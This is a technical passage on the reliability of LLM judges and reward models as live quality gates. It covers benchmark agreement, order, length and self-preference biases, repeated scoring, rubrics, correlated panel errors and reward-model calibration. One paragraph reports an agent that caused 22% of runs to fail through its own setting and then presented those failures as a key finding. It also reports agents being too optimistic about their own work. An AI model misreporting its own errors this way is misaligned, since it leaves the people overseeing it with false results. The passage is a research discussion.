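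Ties comes closest to testing what a gate needs. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a judge should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a larger gap between the two groups than the spread among the correct answers. A cut-off could then separate correct answers from incorrect ones. But Ties evaluates the scores for each prompt separately, so a cut-off that works for rainbow colours may fail on another question.

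*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and averages three runs over the remaining 1,763 cases, so its figures can't be compared with the averages above. Prompting techniques such as those Lail tested also affect scores, which makes results harder to compare across papers.

### Professional work

More recent evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 2026 attempt to automate that decision. The judge was a frontier agent that opened and inspected the files in real applications. Its developers set the cut-off so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line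 with the evaluators' 3.3%, and then ran it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption most favorable to the judge, that it accepted every project people accepted. Even so, more than half of the projects it accepted were unacceptable. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, so it could have helped someone choose between them. It would have failed as a gate, even though its developers had fitted its cut-off to human decisions, an advantage that a generic judge lacks.

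The Center for AI Safety attributes this to how hard the work is to check. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and examine the 3D model to notice the flaws, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

The same page cites a smaller gap from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI calls the grader "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

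RAND, a research institute, lists disagreement with experts among the known problems of LLM judges, particularly in scientific and safety-critical fields. Scale AI uses LLM judges in several of its benchmarks, and when a task is too open-ended to judge directly, it has them answer simple questions written by people. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 7,000 labels for this kind of question, with professionals deciding whether a response met a particular criterion. Because each label applies to a single response, researchers can count a judge's false alarms and missed failures separately, which they can't do when the labels only record a choice between answers.

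### Order, length, self-preference and repeatability

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to quality. Researchers measure such a bias by changing one feature of the input and keeping everything else the same.

Order bias is the easiest to test, because swapping two answers leaves their quality unchanged. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of similar answers. JudgeBench counts every reversal as an error, so its error rates set an upper limit on this bias in later models. GPT-4o reversed its choice on at most 43% of the pairs and o3-mini at high effort on at most 19%, so reasoning seems to help. This bias matters mainly when developers compare versions, because a live gate that scores one reply at a time has no second answer to swap.

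Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by making answers longer without adding information. They took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Both models are now obsolete, but the difference suggests that stronger models are less likely to favor padded answers. If the judge in a release gate still favored length, it would be more lenient towards a wordier new version.

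Self-preference is harder to isolate. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, and a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. A fair test has to use answers whose correctness is known and compare the judge's mistakes on its own answers with its mistakes on another model's.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used two benchmarks with checkable results, one for instruction following and one for programming. They found that self-preference persists even when the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. A more capable judge may not eliminate it either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased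 it.

Newer models also misjudge their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning experiments, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of runs gave no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own work, and used a separate critic agent to review it.

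These observations come from realistic tasks rather than controlled tests. They are weak evidence of self-preference because they don't show whether the models would have been stricter with someone else's work.

Repeatability is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a judge scores the same output again. Benchmarks often average over several runs, as *Beyond Rubrics* does, but a live gate normally runs the judge once. If a judge gives the same refund answer anything from 76 to 84 and the cut-off is 80, whether the customer sees it depends on chance. A repeatable judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge without access to the fare rules could give the bereavement answer 92 every time.

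Replacing the judge model can also change a gate's scores more than its owners expect. Tessl, which sells tools for AI agents, had a Claude Sonnet model, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade the same runs with the same rubric. Scores that depended on qualitative judgement could differ by 25 percentage points between judges. Scores for simple facts, such as whether an agent had deleted a file, stayed stable. This is a vendor's test on its own tasks, but it is consistent with the large effect Kim and colleagues found when they reworded a judge's prompt.

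### How much human disagreement explains

Defenders of generic judges can reply that people are inconsistent too. The annotators in Judge's Verdict had relevant expertise, were trained and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot to continue. Their average kappa was still only 0.801, and five models agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. On this evidence, replacing the judge with a single human annotator would not help.

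Errors in human labels also make judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose half the outputs in a test set are failures and each annotator mislabels 5.3% of the outputs at random. Two annotators then agree on about 90% of outputs, for a kappa of 0.80. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with each annotator on only 94.7% of outputs, for a kappa of 0.89. The other 5.3% would count as the judge's errors even though the annotator made them.

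The same calculation shows that a judge more accurate than any one annotator can agree with people more than they agree with each other, with a kappa above 0.80 and, in this example, up to 0.89. Han and colleagues leave open whether their four super-consistent models are more reliable than people or merely ignore subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

Judges have also improved quickly. The best JudgeBench score rose from 57% with GPT-4o to 81% with o3-mini, which came out less than a year later, and much stronger models are now available. If a team has no labels of its own and an educated outsider could spot its chatbot's mistakes, the team may reasonably expect a current general-purpose model to judge about as well as a hired annotator. That is a good reason to use one for offline monitoring or for testing releases against reference answers.

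This is a weaker argument for using a judge as a live gate, because a hired annotator may not be accurate enough for one. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are failures, the annotator who mislabels 5.3% would catch about 95 of the 100 failures and raise about 525 false alarms, a precision of 15%. Improving the judges does not guarantee that they will be accurate enough, because the models they judge also improve. The Remote Labor Index judge estimated the acceptance rate accurately for older agents but was wrong by a factor of two to three for newer ones.

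### From a benchmark score to a false-alarm rate

A kappa of 0.80 can describe very different judges. Each judge in this table has that kappa on a test set in which half the outputs are failures:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Kappa on the test set | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 100% |

A live gate using the judge in the first row would block about 20 good outputs for each failure it caught, while one using the judge in the last row would block no good outputs.

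Accuracy at choosing between two answers is even harder to convert into a gate's error rates. Suppose a judge puts the correct answer first in 81% of JudgeBench pairs, and its scores for good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of failures, it would have to flag about half of the good outputs. That share could be much lower for a refund chatbot, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and most customers ask easier ones. It could also be higher if the replies depend on rules that the judge was never given.

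The failures in a test set may also differ from those in a finished product. Some of the answers in Judge's Verdict came from a small, 8-billion-parameter model, and some from models that had no documents to consult. Such answers are likely to contain obvious errors, which developers have usually fixed by the time a chatbot reaches customers. The errors that remain are harder to spot.

Kim and colleagues report false-alarm rates for their bibliography test, but none of those rates would apply to the airline. The airline's rate depends on how often the judge marks a correct reply as wrong, for instance by flagging a real exception for bereaved travellers as invented.

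## Experiments with criteria, repeated scoring and panels

Before training a new judge, a company whose current one makes too many errors can give it more precise criteria, have it score each output several times, prompt it to reason before answering, or use a panel of different judges. Each of these has raised accuracy in at least some experiments, though sometimes for reasons that do not apply to a production gate.

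### One extra sentence and eight calls

In April 2026, Ryan Lail tested several such changes on RewardBench 2. Lail and Markham later extended the study to Anthropic's Claude models in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026). Both authors work at Composo, which sells evaluators.

The study uses 1,753 of the benchmark's questions, excluding the Ties domain. The judge sees one of a question's four answers at a time and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It gets the question right if the correct answer has the highest score, and a tie counts as an error. In the baseline, GPT-5.4 scores each answer once with the benchmark's generic prompt.

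Lail made two changes. The first was to add a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, chosen by the question's category. Under the mathematics criterion, the judge must check that the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. Lail fixed the five criteria before collecting any scores, so the results could not influence their wording. The second change was to request eight scores for each answer and average them. The scores differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, and averaging cancels some of that randomness.

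| GPT-5.4 as judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One call with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight calls with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Eight scores cost five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once when a developer requests several scores together. The accuracy figures pool all the questions. When the five categories are weighted equally, as in the official score of Malik and colleagues, accuracy rises from 65.8% to 78.6%. This gain is slightly larger than the pooled one and starts from a lower accuracy.

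Most of the criterion's benefit came from mathematics, where accuracy with one call rose from 61% to 73%. Safety gained 3 points. The changes in the other three categories were too small to distinguish from chance. In instruction following, accuracy went from 34% to 32%, although the criterion told the judge to check every constraint. The judge was presumably bad at checking constraints, so telling it to check them did not help.

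Extra calls helped smaller models more:

| Judge | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Five calls | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For GPT-5.4, the second call brought more than half of the total improvement. With eight calls and a criterion, the mini model reached 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost of the full model, matching the full model's result with eight calls and no criterion. Repeated scoring can also help at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Lail and Markham found that scores still varied there, and eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

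Putting a scored example in the prompt added 1 or 2 points when the judge was called once and almost nothing when it was called eight times. An example from a different category worked as well as one from the same category, so the example probably helped the judge use the scale consistently but taught it little about the task.

Escalating to a larger model also gave disappointing results. In this approach, the mini model scored everything, and the full model scored only the cases where the mini model's eight scores varied a lot. This variation predicted wrong judgments poorly, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. One version used the variation to decide how many calls to make to the full model, and it reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight calls to the mini model did better and cost less.

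The best result in the extended study was 85.8%, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight calls and a criterion, at 1.3 times the baseline cost. Haiku is a small, cheap model, yet it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 83.4% with the same treatment. Lail and Markham describe the 85.8% as a gain of 13.5 points, but their baseline is a single call to Sonnet. They give no single-call figure for Haiku, so its own gain can't be calculated from the paper. Haiku already scored 84.8% with eight calls and no criterion.

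### Ties, categories and the step to a gate

A large part of the gain from repetition may come from breaking ties. With whole numbers from 1 to 10, two good answers often get the same score. Averages of eight scores can differ by an eighth of a point, so they rarely tie. In Lail's study, the number of ties fell from 353 to 77. If these were all ties for first place, the remaining errors are cases in which the judge put a wrong answer first:

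| GPT-5.4 as judge | Correct answer first | Tie | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One call with a criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Eight calls with a criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Repetition removed ties on about 16% of the questions, which raised the share of correct choices by about 10 percentage points and the share of wrong choices by about 6. If every tie was between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have given an accuracy of about 82% after a single call and about 84% after eight, so repetition would have added 2 points instead of 10. The gain from repetition would be larger if many ties involved three answers or only wrong ones.

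The criterion looks better by this measure, even though it added fewer points. With one call, it turned ties into correct choices on 3% of the questions without increasing the share of wrong choices.

A live gate compares one score with a cut-off, so it has no ties to break, but it can still benefit from averaging. The average has finer steps, which gives the gate's owners more places to put the cut-off, and a reply close to the cut-off is less likely to pass or fail by luck. How many replies this affects depends on how much the scores vary. Lail and Markham measured an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points between calls on the same answer, the same as if a judge gave an 8 in nine calls out of ten and a 7 in the tenth. For most replies, then, one call and eight calls would lead to the same decision.

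The criterion also depended on the question's category, which a gate may not have. The benchmark supplies the category, so the judge always received the matching sentence. For an airline's refund bot, the category is known in advance, but a general assistant would first have to classify each request, and a mistake would give the judge the wrong criterion.

A criterion that helps one model can make another less accurate. With one call, the mathematics sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 7. With eight calls, Sonnet's fell from 89% to 75%. Lail and Markham do not explain this drop. A team that switches to a new judge model therefore needs to test its criteria again.

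Lail and Markham also switched off the models' extended reasoning to isolate the effect of the other changes, though the judge still wrote a short explanation before each score. They did not test whether their gains would persist with more reasoning, and suggest that reasoning might provide some of the same benefit as repeated calls.

### From one criterion to a rubric

Lail's criterion is a single sentence, and the judge still gives one overall score. A rubric lists many criteria, and the judge may give a verdict on each. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) gives the usual argument for separate verdicts. A single score requires the judge to weigh many qualities at once and doesn't show how it weighed them, whereas a pass-or-fail question about one quality is easier to answer. *Prosa* builds on Recursive Rubric Decomposition, an earlier method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and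 removes those that overlap or conflict. Its developers reported that the refined rubrics made judges more accurate.

An LLM judge can give a verdict on each criterion in a rubric either in a single call or in a separate call per criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods with three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an output and a criterion. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a single call. The study's main conclusions, which concern how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, were the same either way.

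What the judge splits matters more. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare an answer with a reference and decide whether the reference fully supported it. In one design, the judge broke the answer into separate claims and looked for each in the reference. In another, it broke the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. A third design used one overall rubric and no splitting. On ASQA, a set of questions that need several facts in the answer, the results were far apart:

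| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Half of the answers were complete and half were missing facts, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims, and 87% when it split the reference instead. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing.

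On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers repeat common misconceptions, splitting the answer into claims worked at least as well as the overall rubric for every judge Zhang tested. The bereavement reply contained a false claim of this kind, so an airline would want to check each claim against the fare rules. If the reply had described the discount correctly but omitted the rule that customers must apply before they travel, the judge would have needed a list of the rules to notice the omission.

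These results depend on artificial labels. Zhang made the complete ASQA answers by copying the reference and the incomplete ones by keeping half of the facts. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did better than the overall rubric. In another test, on answers written by a language model, judges that split the reference marked most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete. At a live gate, that strictness could block many short replies that customers would have found adequate.

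A gate has to combine the verdicts on individual criteria into one decision. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compares ways of combining them while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Weighting the criteria, or grouping them into a hierarchy and combining the groups, brought no consistent improvement, and the method of combination mattered less than the choice of criteria.

GoDaddy's engineering blog gives different advice. In *Calibrating Scores of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pathak recommends that the judge go through the rubric and then give one overall score, claiming this is more accurate than adding up points. Pathak cites "research" but names no study, so the claim is weak evidence against a controlled comparison.

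Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, found a benefit from learning how to combine scores. They had ten judges score answers for different qualities, such as truthfulness and clarity, and trained a small model to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The model explained 58% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for a plain average and 35% for the best single judge. A simple linear adjustment reached 54%, so over half of the improvement on the plain average came from fitting the scores to the rating scale. Language models playing characters such as a child or a professor supplied the ratings, so the experiment does not show how well the method predicts real people's preferences.

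All of these methods let a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. That doesn't suit a gate that has to stop false refund rules, because a polite tone shouldn't make up for a wrong deadline. The owners could instead block a reply if it fails any essential criterion, but then the false alarms add up, so a long rubric needs very accurate verdicts on each criterion. Ten criteria that each wrongly flag 2% of good replies would together block about 18% of them if the errors were independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

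### Reasoning before the verdict

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* measured what Lail's study left out. It used small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, on the original RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. These are the results for the largest of them, with 4 billion parameters:

| Change to the judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average relative computation |
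|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| A rubric for the category | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| A stronger model's answer as reference | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Extended reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Extended reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points. Seven labelled examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and needed about eight times the baseline computation.

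Combining three verdicts added 0.3 to 1.6 points, much less than the 6.7 points Lail gained from three scores. A judge that has to choose between two answers cannot declare a tie, so repetition cannot help by breaking ties. The smaller gain fits the idea that tie-breaking accounts for much of Lail's gain, although the models and benchmarks also differ.

Safety was the exception, with the rubric beating reasoning by almost 8 points. The safety rubrics specify what counts as a correct refusal and penalise refusing harmless requests. These rules depend on a company's policy, which a judge cannot deduce by reasoning longer.

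Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check the steps. In safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. In some of the cases they examined, reasoning led the judge to consider things irrelevant to the question. They propose a method for deciding case by case whether to switch reasoning on, so that the judge uses its limited computation where reasoning helps most.

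Both studies use small models, so the gains may differ in size for larger models. The pattern across subjects matches o3-mini's results on JudgeBench.

### Panels and shared errors

The more often judges from different developers are wrong about the same outputs, the fewer of one another's mistakes they can catch.

Suppose k judges each assess an output. For each judge, write 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. If the errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

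σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As ρ rises from 0, where judges share errors only as often as chance would produce, to 1, where they always make the same errors, the panel goes from being equivalent to k independent votes to being equivalent to one, however many judges it has.

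In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a reply against a policy. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

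To see what this costs in accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others. It predicted an accuracy of 94%, and the real panel achieved 72%, a gap of 22 points. Three other datasets showed smaller gaps, but on none of them did the panel beat its best member:

| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
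|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The 0.2-point lead on the main task is too small to be meaningful. Weighting the judges by accuracy did not help much either. The best stable method Kohli tried closed 11% of the gap on one dataset and less on the others.

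Unanimity in the panel was also weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges of the same quality, who would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when the panel disagreed. But a gate that treated unanimous verdicts as proof would be wrong about one time in eleven on similar material.

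Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too, so the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that fewer people chose. Kohli checked the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six.

Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for models from the same developer to 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

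An earlier, widely cited study by Verga and colleagues (2024) found, by Kohli's account, that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two findings are compatible because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. On the main task, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was an improvement on a judge picked at random. The panel also beat GPT-4o, which scored 64.6%. The best judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model that few companies would have picked on reputation.

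A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that has no labels and can't tell which judge is best, but a team with labels can find the best judge and use it alone at a fraction of the price. *SLMJury* (2026) reached the same conclusion after testing how well small models judge whether answers are correct. Its best panel of three scored 89.61% and its best single judge 89.55%. When the judges debated before deciding, they were less accurate than the best of them alone.

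Newer models still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Despite the difference in design, 96% of the language models' verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same developers repeated 95% of the errors, and more reasoning didn't help. No panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

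Some of these errors may be due to the labels. Among outputs rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human labels were at the top two levels, partly because the researchers rounded half-points up. Jev and the three language models gave those levels at most 4% of the time. Averaging a panel's scores does not correct this shift when all the judges mark harshly.

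Sprejer and colleagues' ten judges did much better together than alone because each scored a different criterion. A truthfulness judge and a clarity judge complement each other even if both use the same model. Kohli's nine judges all assessed the same question, so the extra votes were mostly redundant.

### Random errors and consistent errors

The value of repetition to a gate depends on whether the judge's errors recur. Take the judge with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and 10,000 outputs of which 100 are failures. Suppose the gate now runs the judge three times and blocks an output only if all three verdicts are "fail":

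| Judge's errors | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Three calls, all errors random | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Three calls, half of the errors consistent | 81 | 496 | 14% |
| Three calls, all errors consistent | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

In the second row, a good reply has a 10% chance of a false alarm on each call, so the chance of three in a row is 0.1%. Repetition would turn this poor gate into a good one, though it would take two extra calls and miss 17 more failures. In the last row, the judge flags the same 990 good replies every time, so repetition achieves nothing. Most of the benefit disappears even if only half of the errors are consistent. A company can measure how consistent its own judge's errors are by running it three times on labelled replies and counting how many false alarms recur.

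Using three models instead of calling one model three times can remove errors peculiar to a single model, but not errors the models share. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7, independent votes.

Missing information causes this kind of error. Without the fare rules, a judge from another company would have no more reason to doubt the bereavement reply than the first judge had.

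## Reward models and other trained evaluators

A company can also train an evaluator on examples of good and bad answers, whereas better criteria and extra calls leave the judge model itself unchanged. Many trained evaluators are reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences or scores to rate outputs. Developers first built them to train chatbots to write replies that the reward model scores highly. For that purpose, a reward model only has to rank replies to the same prompt, which is not enough for a gate.

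### Learning from pairs of answers

People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model reads each answer separately and gives it a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

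The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller.

Suppose a customer asks about the deadline for a bereavement refund, and the reward model scores the correct answer 1.2 and a wrong one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's estimated chance that a person prefers the correct answer is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the model had originally scored the wrong answer 1.2 and the correct one 0.4, the loss would have been 1.17, and the gradient on the scores in the next training step would have been more than twice as large as with the original scores.

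A reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected answers in the training data, including surface features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many preferred answers are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. The bereavement reply was courteous and specific, so such a model could score it highly.

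Developers can reduce this risk by controlling how they form the pairs. For legal questions, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses on four properties in order: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the source documents support it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. The first property on which two responses differ decides the winner, so thoroughness can't compensate for a wrong answer. If the documents do not contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that tries. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a clear winner, and the developers discarded the rest as ties.

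### Why preference training sets no cut-off

Now add 5 to both scores in the refund example. The correct answer has 6.2 and the wrong one 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and so is everything calculated from it:

σ((r_A + c) − (r_B + c)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's reward scores does not change the training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this constant can be different for every prompt, and concludes that nobody should read a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality. A model could score two refund answers at 1.2 and 0.4 and two baggage answers at 6.2 and 5.4, and its training loss would be as low as if both pairs were on the same level. No single cut-off would work for both topics. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the levels are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, but the loss does nothing to make them comparable.

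*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts reward scores into probabilities before they are used for safety gating. This helps with the scale of the scores but can't fully correct for differences in their level between question types. If the layer's only input is the score, and higher scores map to higher probabilities, the wrong baggage answer at 5.4 will still get a higher probability than the correct refund answer at 1.2. The layer would also need the question type as an input.

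Another remedy is to collect labels that record whether an answer is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) includes an "outside option" in the training data, so a labeller can reject the answers on offer. The reward is then the log-odds that a person would accept the answer rather than reject it. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance and a score of 1.2 means 77%, whatever the prompt. Zero is the natural cut-off for an acceptable answer, but it would be far too lenient for the airline. When a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reply should pass only if the odds that it is acceptable are at least 100 to 1, a score of about 4.6.

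Developers can also train reward models on pointwise labels, where people score each answer on a fixed scale and the model learns to predict the score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the error in these predictions limits how often the model puts two answers in the wrong order. If every predicted score is within 0.1 of the true one, the predicted difference between two answers is off by at most 0.2. Correct ordering does not guarantee accurate scores, however, since a model that scores every answer to a prompt exactly 5 points too high still orders them correctly. Pointwise labels also cost more than pairwise comparisons, and most public preference data consist of pairs.

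*RLBFF* (2025) extracts yes-or-no labels from written feedback, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and trains reward models to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle. These models outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data. The best scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, close to the 80.9% of o3-mini at high effort. Users can also supply their own principle when they run the model, so an airline could check whether a reply agrees with its fare rules. A production gate needs this kind of yes-or-no decision, but JudgeBench tests only the choice between two answers.

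### Evaluators that write before they score

A Bradley–Terry reward model returns a score without an explanation. A generative reward model first writes criteria or reasons, then gives a score or picks an answer. It works much like a prompted judge but is trained to evaluate.

DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek trained in 2025, is one of the best-known reward models. For each query, it writes the relevant principles, criticises the answers against them and scores each answer. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve both the principles and the criticism. It also designed the model to become more accurate with more computation, by producing several sets of principles and scores for the same answers and combining the scores.

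If a model writes new criteria after reading each answer, it may hold two answers to the same question to different standards. A model can avoid this by writing one set of criteria from the query alone. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *CE-RM* with Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model from Alibaba, and compared it with scoring answers directly and with writing criteria for each answer.

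| Benchmark | Answers per query | Direct score | Criteria for each answer | One set of criteria per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Shared criteria helped more when there were more answers to compare. A live gate evaluates one reply at a time, but it still has to apply the same standard to every customer over time, so fixed criteria make sense there too.

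Hu and colleagues then trained a small model, CE-RM-4B, to do the same. They first trained it to imitate about 2,200 evaluations by Qwen3-Max, then trained it further on about 5,700 pairs of answers. For each query, the model wrote four sets of criteria and scored both answers twice under each set, which gave four comparisons per set. If the preferred answer scored higher in three of the four, that set of criteria earned a reward of 0.75.

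The cut-off problem remains with CE-RM-4B, even though it scores single answers from 0 to 10, a format that seems well suited to a gate. The rewards in the second stage of training depend only on which answer scores higher, so adding 2 points to both scores would leave the rewards unchanged, as long as neither score reaches the top of the scale. The meaning of a 7 comes mainly from the Qwen3-Max evaluations that the model imitated at the start, and no person checked that level against an application's requirements.

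The trained model scored 74.6% on RewardBench 2, or 76.3% when it rated each answer four times. That is high for a model with 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3-Max reached 79.8% with the same procedure and no special training.

### Trained evaluators against general-purpose judges

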